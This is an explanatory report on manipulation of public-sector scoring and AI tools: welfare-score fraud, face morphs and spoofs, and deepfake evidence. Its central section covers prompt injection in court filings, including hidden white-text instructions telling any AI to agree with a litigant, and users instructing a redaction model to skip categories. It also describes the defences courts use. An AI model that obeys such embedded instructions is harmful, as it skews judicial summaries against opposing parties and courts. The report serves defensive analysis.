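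Most recorded scores matched the recorded answers, so people had generally falsified the answers instead of overwriting the total. About 415,000 people had answers suspiciously similar to those of others interviewed in the same municipality and month. Of these, 91% were interviewed after 1997, and 97% scored below 47, compared with about 50% of people in the 1993 household survey. Families copying from their neighbours could not have produced the records of one municipality, which listed about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods as interviewed on a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same schooling, earnings and possessions.

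Election patterns also suggest that officials were involved in the manipulation. In the six months before a mayoral election, the jump at 47 was larger where the previous election had been closer. An increase of one standard deviation in competitiveness was associated with a jump about 0.18 standard deviations larger. Camacho and Conover found no such link at other times.

They estimate that about three million people had their scores changed, equal to about a third of the number who should have been eligible according to the surveys, and that this cost about 7% of the health and social security budget. Both are rough calculations. The effect of releasing the formula is also hard to isolate, because the public was learning at about the same time that benefits depended on the score and not just on being interviewed. But a sharp jump exactly at the cutoff is very hard to explain without manipulation.

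The same check would work on any score with a fixed cutoff. Analysts can count the people just above and just below the cutoff each month and look for repeated sets of answers. A jump in the count cannot show which families cheated, and it can also appear when people honestly change their circumstances to qualify. Falsified records can do further harm if analysts later train a new model on them.

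### Training, proofs and source checks

One technical defence, adversarial training, teaches a model to expect manipulation. For each past case, software finds the permitted change that would do most damage. It then adjusts the model's weights to do better on the altered case, and repeats the process many times. In symbols, it chooses the weights *θ* that minimise

the average over cases of [the largest *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + *δ*), *y*) over every permitted *δ*].

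On a risk form, this training would usually shift weight from answers that are easy to falsify to facts that are harder to falsify, such as convictions. Honest defendants would then get less credit for a real job, which would reduce ordinary accuracy just as dropping the answers about drugs would. The training also protects only against the changes that developers thought to include.

A certified bound is a proof that no permitted change can alter a result. For the points tool, the proof is subtraction. Once staff verify jobs, lies about drugs and address can remove at most three points, so nobody whose true score is 13 or more can get below 10. Anyone who has lied their way under the threshold must have a recorded score of 7, 8 or 9, so staff can limit further checks to people with those scores. For complex models, the mathematics often gives only a cautious estimate, and failing to prove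 that a case is safe does not mean that an attack exists. Any such proof also covers only the changes on its list, and the list for the points tool does not include an official deleting two convictions from the police record.

Source checks deter lying by raising the expected penalty. Suppose getting a job takes effort that a defendant values at £400, and being caught lying about having one brings a penalty worth £2,000. The defendant does better on average by lying unless staff catch more than 20% of lies. Checking a random quarter of job claims would be enough, provided that the checks nearly always worked and defendants knew about them. Some honest people, such as a builder paid in cash, would have trouble proving their answers, so staff need to accept other evidence.

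None of this would have stopped a Colombian official who controlled both the answers and the checks, so someone outside the municipality has to do the checking. Camacho and Conover found what they call suggestive evidence of slightly less manipulation where newspaper circulation was higher and where there were more community organisations, but the differences were below a tenth of a standard deviation.

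### Secret rules and the right to challenge a decision

Colombia responded by hiding the formula. Its second census, which began in 2003, used a new questionnaire and a secret scoring rule. In 2016 the government brought in another secret formula, based on predictions of what a household could earn. According to the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Chosen by a Secret Algorithm*, officials argued that people would cheat if they knew how the system worked, and that the cheating would lead to a macroeconomic crisis. The formula was still confidential when the Colombian digital rights group Fundación Karisma published *Comentarios Karisma Directriz* (2025).

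The first census gives the officials' argument some support, since the jump at 47 appeared soon after the formula became known. But it became known to the municipal officials who handled the data, not to claimants, and hiding a rule from the public does not stop insiders from using it. Secrecy did not end cheating by families either. Camacho and Conover cite a study that found individuals manipulating the second census, and families don't need the exact weights to guess that reporting fewer possessions will make them look poorer.

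The main objection to secrecy is that people cannot challenge a decision if they do not know how an official reached it. Moore, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System*, compare an opaque tool to "a witness they cannot cross-examine". Glenn Rodríguez had this problem with his COMPAS score in New York. Someone scored by a secret formula may still get a wrong fact corrected, but cannot argue that the formula gives a fact the wrong weight.

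Independent auditors could test the weights without publishing them, and Privacy International and Fundación Karisma have asked for audits of the Colombian formula. An audit would help find errors that affect many people, but it would be much less likely to catch an error in one claimant's form, such as a listed car that they sold last year.

The objection is therefore a good argument against complete secrecy, at least where liberty or basic income is at stake, but it doesn't mean a public body has to publish everything. Moore and colleagues themselves say that releasing a tool's source code is generally neither necessary nor sufficient. They ask instead that decision-makers and the people affected can understand its logic, and that outsiders can test it. Openness also achieves little without a working appeal. Privacy International cites a 2001 ruling in which Colombia's Constitutional Court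 found that people had no adequate means of challenging their classification, even though municipal officials already had the formula by then.

A better compromise is to disclose the scoring rule but keep the checks secret. Each person would see their own answers, how each one affected the score and how to correct a mistake. Staff would not reveal which claims they planned to verify, and nobody needs that information to contest a result. Benefit offices have a stronger case for hiding the details of a fraud model while its flags lead only to further review, but a person whose payments are stopped needs to know why.

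People will compare notes, as Rodríguez did with other prisoners, so even individual explanations will gradually reveal the rule. Public bodies should plan for that by relying on facts that are hard to fake. They could also change the rule often to make old advice useless, but each change would disrupt people's scores, as any other model update does. Checking a random sample of claims creates similar uncertainty for cheats and keeps the rule the same for everyone.

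### Morphed photographs

Attacks on face matching target the photograph on file, the face in front of the camera or the connection between them. A morph is a single photograph that blends two people's faces. If one of them gets a passport with a morph, both may be able to use it. If someone on probation could enrol with a morph, an accomplice might be able to complete the online check-ins.

Better face matching has not solved the problem of morphs. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports on a May 2026 presentation by Mei Ngan of NIST. Over seven years, leading developers' software became much less likely to fail to recognise ordinary photographs of the right person, but its vulnerability to morphs barely improved. A morph resembles both people, so software that tolerates ageing and poor lighting may well accept it. Ngan suggested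 that software able to tell twins apart might also solve this problem.

Separate software can look for morphs, and Ngan and Grother (2025) describe two types in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*. Single-image detectors search the suspect photograph for traces of editing. They can work well on morphs made with programs used in their training, but often do very poorly on others. Differential detectors also use a second photograph known to be genuine, such as one taken at a border gate, and their accuracy varies less from one morphing program to another.

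Detectors trained on known attacks can perform poorly on unfamiliar morphs. In the July 2020 edition of NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4*, Ngan, Grother and colleagues found that single-image detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs when they wrongly flagged 1% of genuine photographs. The exception was a detector from the University of Bologna, which missed only 5% of the morphs made with the university's own techniques.

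Detection has improved since then. At the same false-alarm rate, one leading differential detector now catches about 72% of morphs, which may still be too few for automatic decisions. If 10 of 100,000 passport applications contained a morph, the detector would catch about seven and wrongly flag about 1,000 honest applicants, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. NIST's *FATE MORPH* compares detectors at a stricter setting, with false alarms on 0.3% of genuine photographs. That would reduce the false flags to about 300, but the detector would also miss more morphs. Ngan suggested running detectors in the background at first and investigating the flagged cases afterwards. This would also help show how common morphs are, which nobody yet knows.

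Ngan and Grother say that agencies can greatly reduce the threat from morphed photographs if they can trust how the photograph was taken. For a probation service, this means having staff take the photograph on file instead of accepting one from the person. This source check works equally well against morphing programs that don't exist yet.

### Spoofed faces

A spoof, or presentation attack, puts something false in front of the camera, such as a printed photograph, a screen or a mask. NIST's 2023 test covered 82 spoof-detection programs from 45 developers. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reported these results for the best program on each type of impersonation, with 1% of genuine images wrongly flagged as spoofs.

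| Attack | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Photograph or screen, with edges and hands visible | 0% |
| Photograph or screen, zoomed in to hide them | 0.5% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% |
| An attack NIST did not name | 13% |

These figures overstate how well a single program would perform, because different programs did best on different attacks and a buyer cannot know which attack to expect. When the attacker's aim was to avoid recognition rather than impersonate someone, the best program missed the unnamed attack 62% of the time. Combining the scores of four of the more accurate programs worked better than the best single program on every type of impersonation, so a public body may gain from using several.

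The US Department of Homeland Security has since tested complete systems. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* covers 12 passive systems, which only examine the image, and six active ones, which ask the user to perform an action, such as turning their head. One passive system and three active ones met the minimum standard for catching attacks. That passive system missed 1.7% of attacks and wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of real users. One active system caught every attack but rejected about 6% of real users. At that rate, a probation service would reject about 60 of every 1,000 people who checked in properly.

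NIST's test did not cover injection attacks, in which someone feeds a false image or video into the software without using the camera. A detector that is excellent at spotting masks may be no help against injection attacks. The risk is greatest when people use their own phones, because the service cannot confirm that the image came from the phone's camera. Asking someone with a suspicious check-in to attend in person would avoid the problem, although honest people would also have to spend time travelling.

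### Evidence that may be fake

Courts face a harder version of the problem because they usually have no control over how someone made or stored a recording. Maura Grossman, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, co-leads a Canadian team that is building a free tool to help courts identify AI-generated evidence. The tool uses several detection programs, which examine a file and vote on whether it is real. CityNews' *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is 'challenging'* (2026), a Canadian Press report from October, says that Grossman has tried the tool in two real situations and that both times the programs disagreed too much to be helpful.

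Two attempts are too few to calculate an error rate, and a tool that reports disagreement is safer than one that guesses. But the result matches the difficulty Grossman describes. Social media sites compress images and usually strip the metadata, the stored details of when and how a file was made. Forwarding a file by email can change it further. By the time a case reaches court, perhaps three years later, the original has often disappeared.

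Adding more programs helps much less when compression has removed the clues they look for in a file. If five programs are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, a majority vote is right about 94% of the time. If compression reduces each program's accuracy to 55%, the majority is right only about 59% of the time. The true figure could be lower, because programs that look for the same missing clues tend to make the same mistakes.

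Fake evidence also makes it easier to attack real evidence. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, by the Canadian lawyer Kyla Lee (October 2026), describes new guidance that warns judges about both dangers. Under the guidance, judges should check a claim of fakery against the rest of the evidence, rather than accept it just because the technology exists or dismiss it out of hand. In *R. v. Medow* (2025), for instance, an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes exist but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

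Checking where a video came from is usually more informative than studying its pixels. A court can ask who recorded it, whether the original is still on the device, who has handled it since and whether another camera or a witness recorded the same event. These checks depend on someone keeping the original, so police and lawyers should copy it from the device at the start of a case, before anyone disputes it.

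## Language models that read case files: hidden instructions and unstable answers

If a court uses a language model to read briefs, a brief can mislead the court even when the court has verified who wrote it. The brief may be genuine but contain a hidden instruction to the model. Even when nobody has tampered with anything, the model may decide the same case differently on a second reading.

### Why a filing can act as an instruction

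The formulas behind most risk scores accept only certain kinds of answer, such as a number of convictions, so a defendant can give false answers but cannot change the formula. A language model lacks this protection because it receives the court's request for a summary, the claimant's brief and the defendant's reply as one stretch of text, and must infer from the wording and layout which parts are requests and which are material. Developers train models to put the operator's requests first, but this learned tendency can fail. CNJ's *Nota Técnica* (2026), a decision by the National Council of Justice, which oversees Brazil's courts, treats this mixing of instructions and data as what separates prompt injection from older kinds of security failure.

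Courts are more exposed to hidden instructions than most users of language models because the people who supply the text want to win. They can hide an instruction in a petition, an attachment, a comment or an image that software converts into text. CNJ warns that such an instruction could make a model distort a summary, leave out an argument or change a case's priority. Probation services have a similar problem because the transcripts that Justice Transcribe summarises contain the words of the person under supervision.

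A system's user can also be its attacker. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026), which examines language models in policing, considers software that redacts sensitive information from documents. A user could avoid the redaction by instructing the model to change or drop the categories of information it should remove. A judge in England and Wales might then exclude the evidence under section 78 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which applies when admitting evidence would make proceedings too unfair.

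### Where advocacy ends and injection begins

Prompt injection means placing text in material that a language model reads so that the model treats the text as an instruction. Persuasion, which is an advocate's job, means giving a reader reasons to reach a conclusion. Grammar alone does not distinguish them, because nearly every brief ends by telling the court what to do. If a brief says that the court should dismiss the appeal, a model writing a summary should report that this party wants a dismissal. If the brief tells the model to leave out the other side's case and the model does so, the prompt injection has worked.

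Two useful questions are whether the other side can see the text and whether the text gives a reason or instructs the software.

| | Offers reasons | Gives the software an order |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Ordinary advocacy | Injection that the other side can challenge |
| Hidden | Secret argument | Secret injection |

Hiding text in a case file is wrong even if the text is a sound legal argument, because the opponent cannot answer it. A Connecticut judge, Walter Spader Jr., compared a hidden instruction to having an automated agent communicate secretly with a juror. A visible instruction to the software isn't secret, but whoever writes it is still trying to get a result without giving a reason for it.

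A harder case is a brief that a lawyer has tuned to sway a model, using only visible text and honest arguments, with no instructions to the model. Suppose the model's chance of siding with the claimant ranges from 40% to 65% depending on how the brief words the same arguments. A lawyer with access to the same model could test 50 drafts and file the one that did best.

This counts as advocacy under the table above, and there is a good argument for keeping it there. Lawyers have always written with a particular judge in mind, and a draft that a model finds easier to follow may be clearer for people too. But if the winning draft differs from the others only in the order of its paragraphs or a repeated phrase, the lawyer is exploiting a fault in the model. The opponent could read the whole brief and still be unable to tell why it worked, so seeing it would not give them a fair chance to reply.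 They could tune their own brief, but the result would then depend partly on who could afford more drafts.

A ban on tuned briefs would be almost impossible to enforce, because they look like any other brief. The court is in a much better position to fix the problem, because it can test whether rewording a brief changes the model's answer and refuse to rely on the model when it does.

### Attempts in Connecticut and Brazil

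In the Connecticut case, a man representing himself sued a company, New York Bariatric Group. In July 2026 he filed documents containing instructions, in white three-point type, for any AI model reading them to agree with him. Court staff noticed that two filings had more white space than his others. Koebler (2026), in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, reports that journalists downloaded the filings from the court's website and found the hidden text themselves.

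Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*, quotes the court's order of 6 August at length. The judge found that the white text had no effect on any ruling because the court does not use AI to review filings. He still punished the attempt by withdrawing the man's permission to file electronically and requiring him to file on paper. Filing on paper also removes white text, because printers do not print it.

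The man said he was auditing the court's systems. He told Koebler that the instruction could do little harm because either the court used no AI and nobody would find it, or the court did use AI and the audit would reveal this. But if a model had obeyed the instruction, the court would have received a biased summary, perhaps without anyone realising. An honest auditor could have used a marker that favoured nobody and told the court about it. The judge did not believe the man's explanation, partly because he hid more messages, which he described as a joke, after receiving notice of the hearing.

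On 12 May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, punished lawyers who had put hidden commands in a claim. Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ) confirms that the court's AI system, Galileu, detected the commands, issued an alert and blocked the suspicious content before the judge checked it. The fine was about $16,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*. An article published by OAB-MT, the Mato Grosso branch of Brazil's bar association, says the claim still partly succeeded because the defendant never responded.

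Days later, Brazil's Superior Tribunal de Justiça, one of the country's highest courts, said it had found injected petitions among its own cases and would look for more. These cases show that litigants try injection, but not how often it works. Courts know only about the attempts they caught, and a successful injection would probably produce a summary that looks ordinary.

Rules written to stop lawyers from citing invented cases do not address this problem. The Connecticut judge pointed out that a duty to verify what AI produces targets bad output, whereas an injection corrupts the input. A clerk could confirm that every case in a summary exists without learning that a hidden instruction had made the model omit the defendant's best argument.

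### When the same case gets different answers

A model is unstable when its answer changes for reasons unrelated to the merits of the case, without anyone engineering the change. The cause might be a synonym, the order in which the model reads the two briefs, or a second run on identical text. Unlike changes an adversary chooses, these can help either side by chance. They still make a model easier to attack, because a litigant who can test many wordings can choose one that happens to produce a favorable answer.

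Suppose a model decides a particular case for the claimant in 80% of runs and for the defendant in 20%. Two claimants with identical cases get different results if the first wins and the second loses, or the reverse:

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%.

The court could instead run the model five times and take the majority answer. If the runs are independent, the claimant wins at least three of the five with probability

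0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² ≈ 94%.

Two identical claimants would then get different results about 11% of the time (2 × 0.94 × 0.06). The vote makes decisions much more consistent, but it may not make them more accurate. If the defendant should have won, the vote raises the chance of a wrong decision from 80% to 94%. Voting barely improves consistency when the model's answers are almost evenly split. If the claimant wins in 55% of runs, two identical claimants get different results 49.5% of the time without a vote and about 48% of the time with one.

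Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, measured how often models answer identical text differently. They took 500 US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented, and had a model condense each into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with the names changed. They then asked three models which party should win, 20 times per question. They set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness in their word choice, to zero.

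| Model | Questions with at least one differing answer | Agreement with the real court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

A fourth model, o1, gave inconsistent answers to 14 of the 50 questions the researchers tried, though they could not set its temperature to zero. All four models are now old, so the percentages are out of date. The method is still useful, and so is the finding that a temperature of zero did not guarantee a repeatable answer. The researchers could not inspect the models, but they suggest the answers varied because different servers may round numbers slightly differently or add them in a different order.

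The first column of results overstates how erratic the models were. A question counted as unstable if even one of its 20 answers differed from the rest, and at that rate two litigants would get different results only 9.5% of the time. The test could also miss rare disagreements, because a model that gives the minority answer in 2% of runs will still give the same answer in all 20 runs about two-thirds of the time. The cases had also divided real judges. *Prompting from the bench* (2025), a study of how models interpret legal language, notes that they required weighing all the issues in a dispute, so the results are less informative about narrower tasks such as interpreting one phrase.

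Claude 3.5 was by far the most stable of the three main models, but it agreed with the courts no more often than GPT-4o did. Consistency alone is therefore weak evidence that a model is right. In split cases, even agreement with the court is only a rough measure of accuracy, because one of the judges disagreed with the decision.

A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had just weighed the competing interests differently each time. This is a problem for anyone who relies on a reviewer to catch the inconsistency, because a judge who saw only one answer would have found nothing wrong with it.

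### A model that followed the law every time

More recent models have done much better on at least one legal task. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave GPT-5 a case that other researchers had given to 61 US federal judges. A woman was badly hurt in a car her friend was driving. The accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, and both people lived in the other state. The judge had to decide which state's law applied. As the case described them, Kansas law capped damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, while Nebraska law would allow her the full $750,000.

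In half of the versions, the court sat in Wyoming, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. In the other half, it sat in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The designers took that to be the state where both people lived. They also varied which person seemed more sympathetic, for example by making one a paramedic or a drug dealer. There were eight versions in all, and Posner and Saran ran GPT-5 on each one 25 times.

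GPT-5 reached the legally expected result in all 200 runs, compared with 52% of the human judges, and sympathy made no difference to its results. Posner and Saran then told the model that it was in an experiment and should consider sympathy directly, and the results were identical. By contrast, earlier work they cite by Waldon and colleagues found that slight changes of wording often produced markedly different answers to legal questions.

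The gap between the model and the judges is probably smaller than it looks. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's test has only one right answer, because it lets a court weigh several connections to each state. Wyoming's rule leaves less room for argument, and every judge followed it in two of the four Wyoming versions. The judges also had only 50 minutes and no clerks. Some may have been trying to avoid a cap they thought unjust to a seriously injured woman, and many people would consider that part of a judge's job.

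The result also comes from a single dispute. Twenty-five runs of one version without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to about 11% for that version, at the 95% confidence level. If the error rate was the same in all eight versions, the 200 runs together lower that limit to about 1.5%. Neither figure applies to other areas of law. The test reworded the court's instructions and used papers with no planted injection, so it does not show what would happen if a party tuned its brief or hid instructions in the papers.

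Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with seven other models. Gemini 3 Pro also followed the law in every run. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 92% of runs, GPT-4o in 90%, o4-mini in 79% and Llama 4 Maverick in 75%. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 each did so in 50%.

GPT-4.1's 50% score came from a consistent error rather than random guessing. It was right in every South Dakota run and wrong in every Wyoming run, apparently because it always chose the law of the state where the two people lived. Two litigants with identical cases would therefore have received the same answer. Taking the majority answer from five runs, or even 500, would not have corrected the error, and only a comparison with the correct rule could reveal it.

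### How a role or a summary can change the result

An earlier experiment shows how much can depend on the way a court sets up a model. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) compared GPT-4o with 31 US federal judges on a simulated appeal against a war crimes conviction. GPT-4o decided each of four versions 25 times. The versions varied whether precedent supported upholding or reversing the conviction, and whether the defendant was remorseful or openly contemptuous of the tribunal. The precedent affected GPT-4o's decisions but the defendant's attitude did not, whereas the judges were influenced by the defendant's attitude and not by the precedent.

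GPT-4o followed precedent less faithfully than this suggests. It upheld the conviction in 49 of 50 runs when precedent supported doing so. When precedent supported reversal, the rate fell by only about 22 percentage points, to roughly three-quarters. Posner and Saran suspect a bias towards upholding convictions, perhaps because most real appeals fail.

When GPT-4o was asked to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar instead of deciding the appeal as a judge, precedent had a stronger effect, although the legal question was the same. Its answers also began to vary with how sympathetic the defendant was. When it was told to act as a judge but take sympathy into account, the effect of precedent disappeared. GPT-4.1 tended to go against precedent at a temperature of 0.7 and to follow it at 1.0. Gemini 3 Pro followed precedent at both temperatures and was unaffected by sympathy.

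The trial judgment ran to about 164,000 words, more than GPT-4o could read at once, so the researchers gave it summaries of the judgment and the precedent. Three of the four newer models that could read everything reacted to the defendant's character at one or more temperature settings, and Posner and Saran think the summaries may have removed the subtle cues. Those cues were legally irrelevant, but in another case a summary might omit a witness who supports an alibi. A model working from that summary could give the same answer every time because it lacked the evidence that would have made the case difficult.

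### Separating the court's instructions from the parties' text

The basic defence against injection is to label everything from outside the court as material to analyse, not instructions to follow. CNJ's *Nota Técnica N. 2635739 de 09 de junho de 2026* (2026), the technical guidance that accompanied the council's decision, recommends treating all case documents as untrusted data. A separate system should prepare the documents before they reach the model and record the document and page each passage came from.

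This reduces the risk but does not remove it, because the labels are also text that the model has to interpret. A stricter design would have one model read the filing and fill in a fixed form, while the software that acts on the form never reads the filing. An injection could then put a wrong entry in the form, but could not give that software new instructions.

Separating instructions to the model from the case material is also harder when the evidence itself consists of instructions. In a blackmail case, the most important exhibit may be a message ordering the victim to delete everything and tell nobody, and a model that ignored such sentences would miss that evidence.

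### Finding hidden text

Hidden text is the easiest kind of injection to remove. CNJ recommends recording each passage's font size, colour, contrast and position so that software can separate the text a reader would normally see from the rest of the file. The model receives only the visible text. The system keeps the rest, with its source and the reason for setting it aside, because it may be evidence of misconduct.

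Invisible text can be legitimate. A searchable scan has a layer of invisible text behind the image, and many documents contain picture descriptions for blind readers. A court that treated all invisible text as an attack would accuse honest lawyers. Software can instead convert each page to an image, read what a person would see and compare it with the text stored in the file. A small difference is probably a scanning error, but a whole extra paragraph is worth a clerk's review. This comparison does not detect instructions written in visible text, such as on page 90 of an attachment that nobody reads.

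Detectors that judge the meaning of a passage could catch visible instructions, but they have to balance missed attacks against false alarms. *CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025) presents a general-purpose detector that works like a trial. One model argues that a text is harmless, another argues that it is an injection, and a third decides. The detector raised fewer false alarms than a single model asked directly, but was generally worse at detecting injections. A court might accept that trade-off if every alarm led to a disciplinary inquiry, but if an alarm only meant that a clerk read the page, catching more attacks would be worth the extra reading.

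### Limiting what the model can do

A model that can only produce a summary can do less damage than one that can also send letters, open other people's files or change a hearing date. Courts can enforce such limits outside the model, so the limits hold even when an injection succeeds. CNJ also recommends fixed answer formats and filters that block output unsuited to the tool's purpose, such as the words "I convict" from a summarising tool.

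Filters work well against leaks of passwords or confidential data, because software can recognise these. They are much weaker against a slanted summary. CNJ acknowledges that a summary can look impartial and still be influenced by a hidden instruction. Limiting what the model can do does not solve this, because a judge who reads the summary can still act on it.

### Using repeated runs as a warning

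Repeated runs are more useful for revealing doubt than for choosing an answer by majority vote, which can entrench a mistake. In the earlier example, where the model answered for the claimant 80% of the time, a set of five runs would include both answers about 67% of the time. A court that saw a four-to-one split, rather than only the majority answer, would know that the model could answer either way, and a judge could decide the case without it.

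Varying something irrelevant between runs, such as which party's brief comes first, would be better still. If the model always favors the party whose brief it reads last, five runs in the same order will give the same answer and the fault will go unnoticed. Using different models can also expose errors that only one of them makes. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's test, all three main models were unstable on only 24 of the 500 questions. But the models agreed with each other in 70% to 79% of comparisons, far more often than they agreed with the courts, so they may share some mistakes.

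Running the model several times and taking the majority answer offers little protection against hidden instructions, because every run reads the same planted text. If the instructions cut the chance of a right answer from 80% to 20% per run, a majority vote of five runs will be wrong about 94% of the time.

### Linking each statement to its source

Linking each sentence of a summary to the page it is based on lets a clerk check the sentence in seconds. This is a good defence against invented facts, and it exposes some injections, because a conclusion that comes from a hidden instruction will have no evidence to link to. CNJ argues that human review becomes a formality, especially in courts with a heavy caseload, without such links, records of what the system did and warnings about suspicious passages.

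Checking a summary's links to its source passages does not show what the summary left out. Every sentence may be accurate and correctly linked even though the summary omits the only witness who saw the defendant elsewhere. A reviewer who checks 20 links and finds them all correct may even trust the summary more than they should.

The parties are most likely to notice what is missing, because they know their own cases and have good reason to complain. A court could send them the summary and allow a few days for objections before the judge reads it. This would also help expose a tuned brief, since the opponent would see that the summary was unfair even without knowing the cause. The court would have to disclose that it had used a model, and the delay would make the method unsuitable for urgent bail hearings. It would also work less well for people without lawyers, who may not know which omissions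 matter.

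## Documentation that lets a new team run and repair the system

Monitoring, human review and source checks depend on staff who know how a system works. Somebody has to know, for example, that the software treats a blank answer as "no", or that managers set a threshold at 25% because officers could not supervise more people. If these people leave without writing down what they know, the system will keep producing scores, but their successors may not notice when it goes wrong or know how to fix it.

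The Ministry of Justice's *SAFE-D principles booklet* therefore calls proper documentation "crucial" to keeping data, models and systems robust, especially when personnel change. The idea goes back at least to the Alan Turing Institute's *Process Based Governance in Action* (2023), a guide for another department, which called documentation "essential" for the same purpose. Neither text spells out the reasoning, but it seems to be this:

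1. To keep a system accurate as conditions change, its maintainers have to know what it assumes.
2. Often only a few people know.
3. Those people leave.
4. Written records can pass their knowledge on to whoever comes next.

So good records help keep a system robust when staff change. The fourth step of this argument is the weakest, while the first is hard to dispute, since nobody can check whether an assumption still holds without knowing what it is.

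### How knowledge gets lost

A software project's "truck factor" is the number of people who would have to leave before it got into serious trouble. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (Avelino, Passos and colleagues, 2016) estimated it for 133 popular open-source projects and found that it was one or two in 65% of them. A government risk tool isn't an open-source project, but it would not be surprising if two analysts held most of the knowledge about the tool's formula.

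Suppose two analysts understand a risk score, and each independently has a 15% chance of leaving in any year. The chance that both have gone is about 31% after five years and 92% after 20. Twenty years is a realistic lifetime for a score, because the general reoffending predictor that the Ministry checked in 2024 was built on data about people from early 2002. In practice, people also leave at the same time, such as when a department cuts jobs or a team moves to another city.

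Written records do not pass on everything. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new kind of laser. None succeeded using written sources alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. This kind of knowledge, which people use but struggle to put into words, is called tacit knowledge.

Software has a similar problem. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur described a team that took over a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The new team had full documentation and advice from the original developers, but it still proposed clumsy patches for problems the existing design could already handle, even though the documentation discussed how at length. The original developers spotted these mistakes instantly.

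Most risk scores are much simpler than a compiler. An analyst can write out a whole logistic regression, including its weights, on one page. A newcomer is more likely to lack knowledge of the data, such as which questions officers answer carelessly. That knowledge is often unwritten only because nobody asked for it, and a good handover interview could bring it out. Judging whether a strange result is an error or a real change is closer to the case of Collins's lasers, and people probably learn it best by working beside someone who can already do it.

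Records also go out of date. If staff change a system ten times a year and record each change 90% of the time, then after three years the record will be missing three changes on average, and the chance that it is complete will be about 4%. A wrong record can do more harm than a missing one, because a newcomer who has no record will at least look at the code.

The Ministry of Justice's *Engineering AI Governance Framework* tells teams to update documentation whenever a system changes. It also shows how easily records become inconsistent. It says such frameworks will be reviewed every year and, two sentences later, that this one will be reviewed every three months. Its web page gives the dates of its last review, 12 December 2025, and the next one due, 12 March 2026, so readers who see the same dates long afterwards know to use it with care.

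### The West Coast rail failure

The best British example of lost assumptions comes from a rail franchise competition, where the model at fault was not AI. In August 2012 the Department for Transport announced plans to award the InterCity West Coast franchise to First Group. Virgin, a rival bidder that already ran the line, took legal action. While preparing its defence, the department found errors in its own work and cancelled the competition on 3 October. The National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012) reported staff and adviser costs of £8.9 million to date, with further costs to the taxpayer expected.

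The errors concerned a loan that a bidder's parent company might have to guarantee, to make the operator less likely to default. The department calculated the size of the loan with a model whose results were in 2010 prices, but officials read them as ordinary cash sums. According to the Department for Transport's *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry*, this understated the loans by about 50%. At 3% inflation, £100 million in 2010 prices is about £143 million in 2022 prices, and 2022 fell within the 15-year franchise. Labelling the result "2010 prices" might have prevented the mistake.

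A second assumption was also wrong. The model assumed that a 1% change in national income would change rail revenue by about 1.4%, but the figure in the guidance for bidders was 1.8%. With the higher figure, some of the loans would have had to be two or three times as large. With the loans the department actually asked for, the chance of a default could have been around 30%, compared with its target of 4.4%.

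Analysts had built the model for internal discussions about a different part of the franchise. The National Audit Office found that it received no extra checks when the department put it to this new use. Witnesses remembered an internal review, but the inquiry found no record of a model audit. The analysts appear to have believed that someone else was responsible for checking whether the results made sense.

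Turnover made it harder to see who was responsible. About 500 staff left the department in the relevant period, and it had four permanent secretaries (its most senior officials) in two years. Responsibility for the competition passed from one directorate to another in early April 2012, and witnesses disagreed about who had held it in the months before.

Officials lost some information as they copied it from one paper to the next. In June 2012 a committee used its judgement to set the loans, asking First for less than the model suggested and Virgin for more. A paper for the committee's July meeting said that First's figure reflected "the view taken by the Department" after adjusting for risk. The version for a more senior committee left those words out, so the figure appeared to come straight from the calculation.

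Better records alone would not have saved the competition. The Department for Transport's *Final report of the Laidlaw inquiry released* (2012) attributes the failure to poor planning, a complex organisation and weak governance. A clearly labelled model would not have stopped the committee from treating the two bidders inconsistently. Outside lawyers noticed in time that the department might have departed from its published method, but nobody formally raised this with senior officials.

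### The Macpherson review and the AQuA Book

The failure prompted Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's permanent secretary, to review models across government. HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models* (2013) counted just under 500 "business critical" models, whose errors could do serious financial, legal or reputational damage. They ranged from pension forecasts to pandemic planning, so the review's lessons apply to models in general.

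Departments told the review that documentation could suffer when time was short, and that models were hard to track and update after a reorganisation moved them between departments. The review recommended that each model have a single senior owner and a clear record of its purpose, limits and checks. It also called for a set process for handing over responsibility when the owner changes, and suggested more extensive checking after staff changes.

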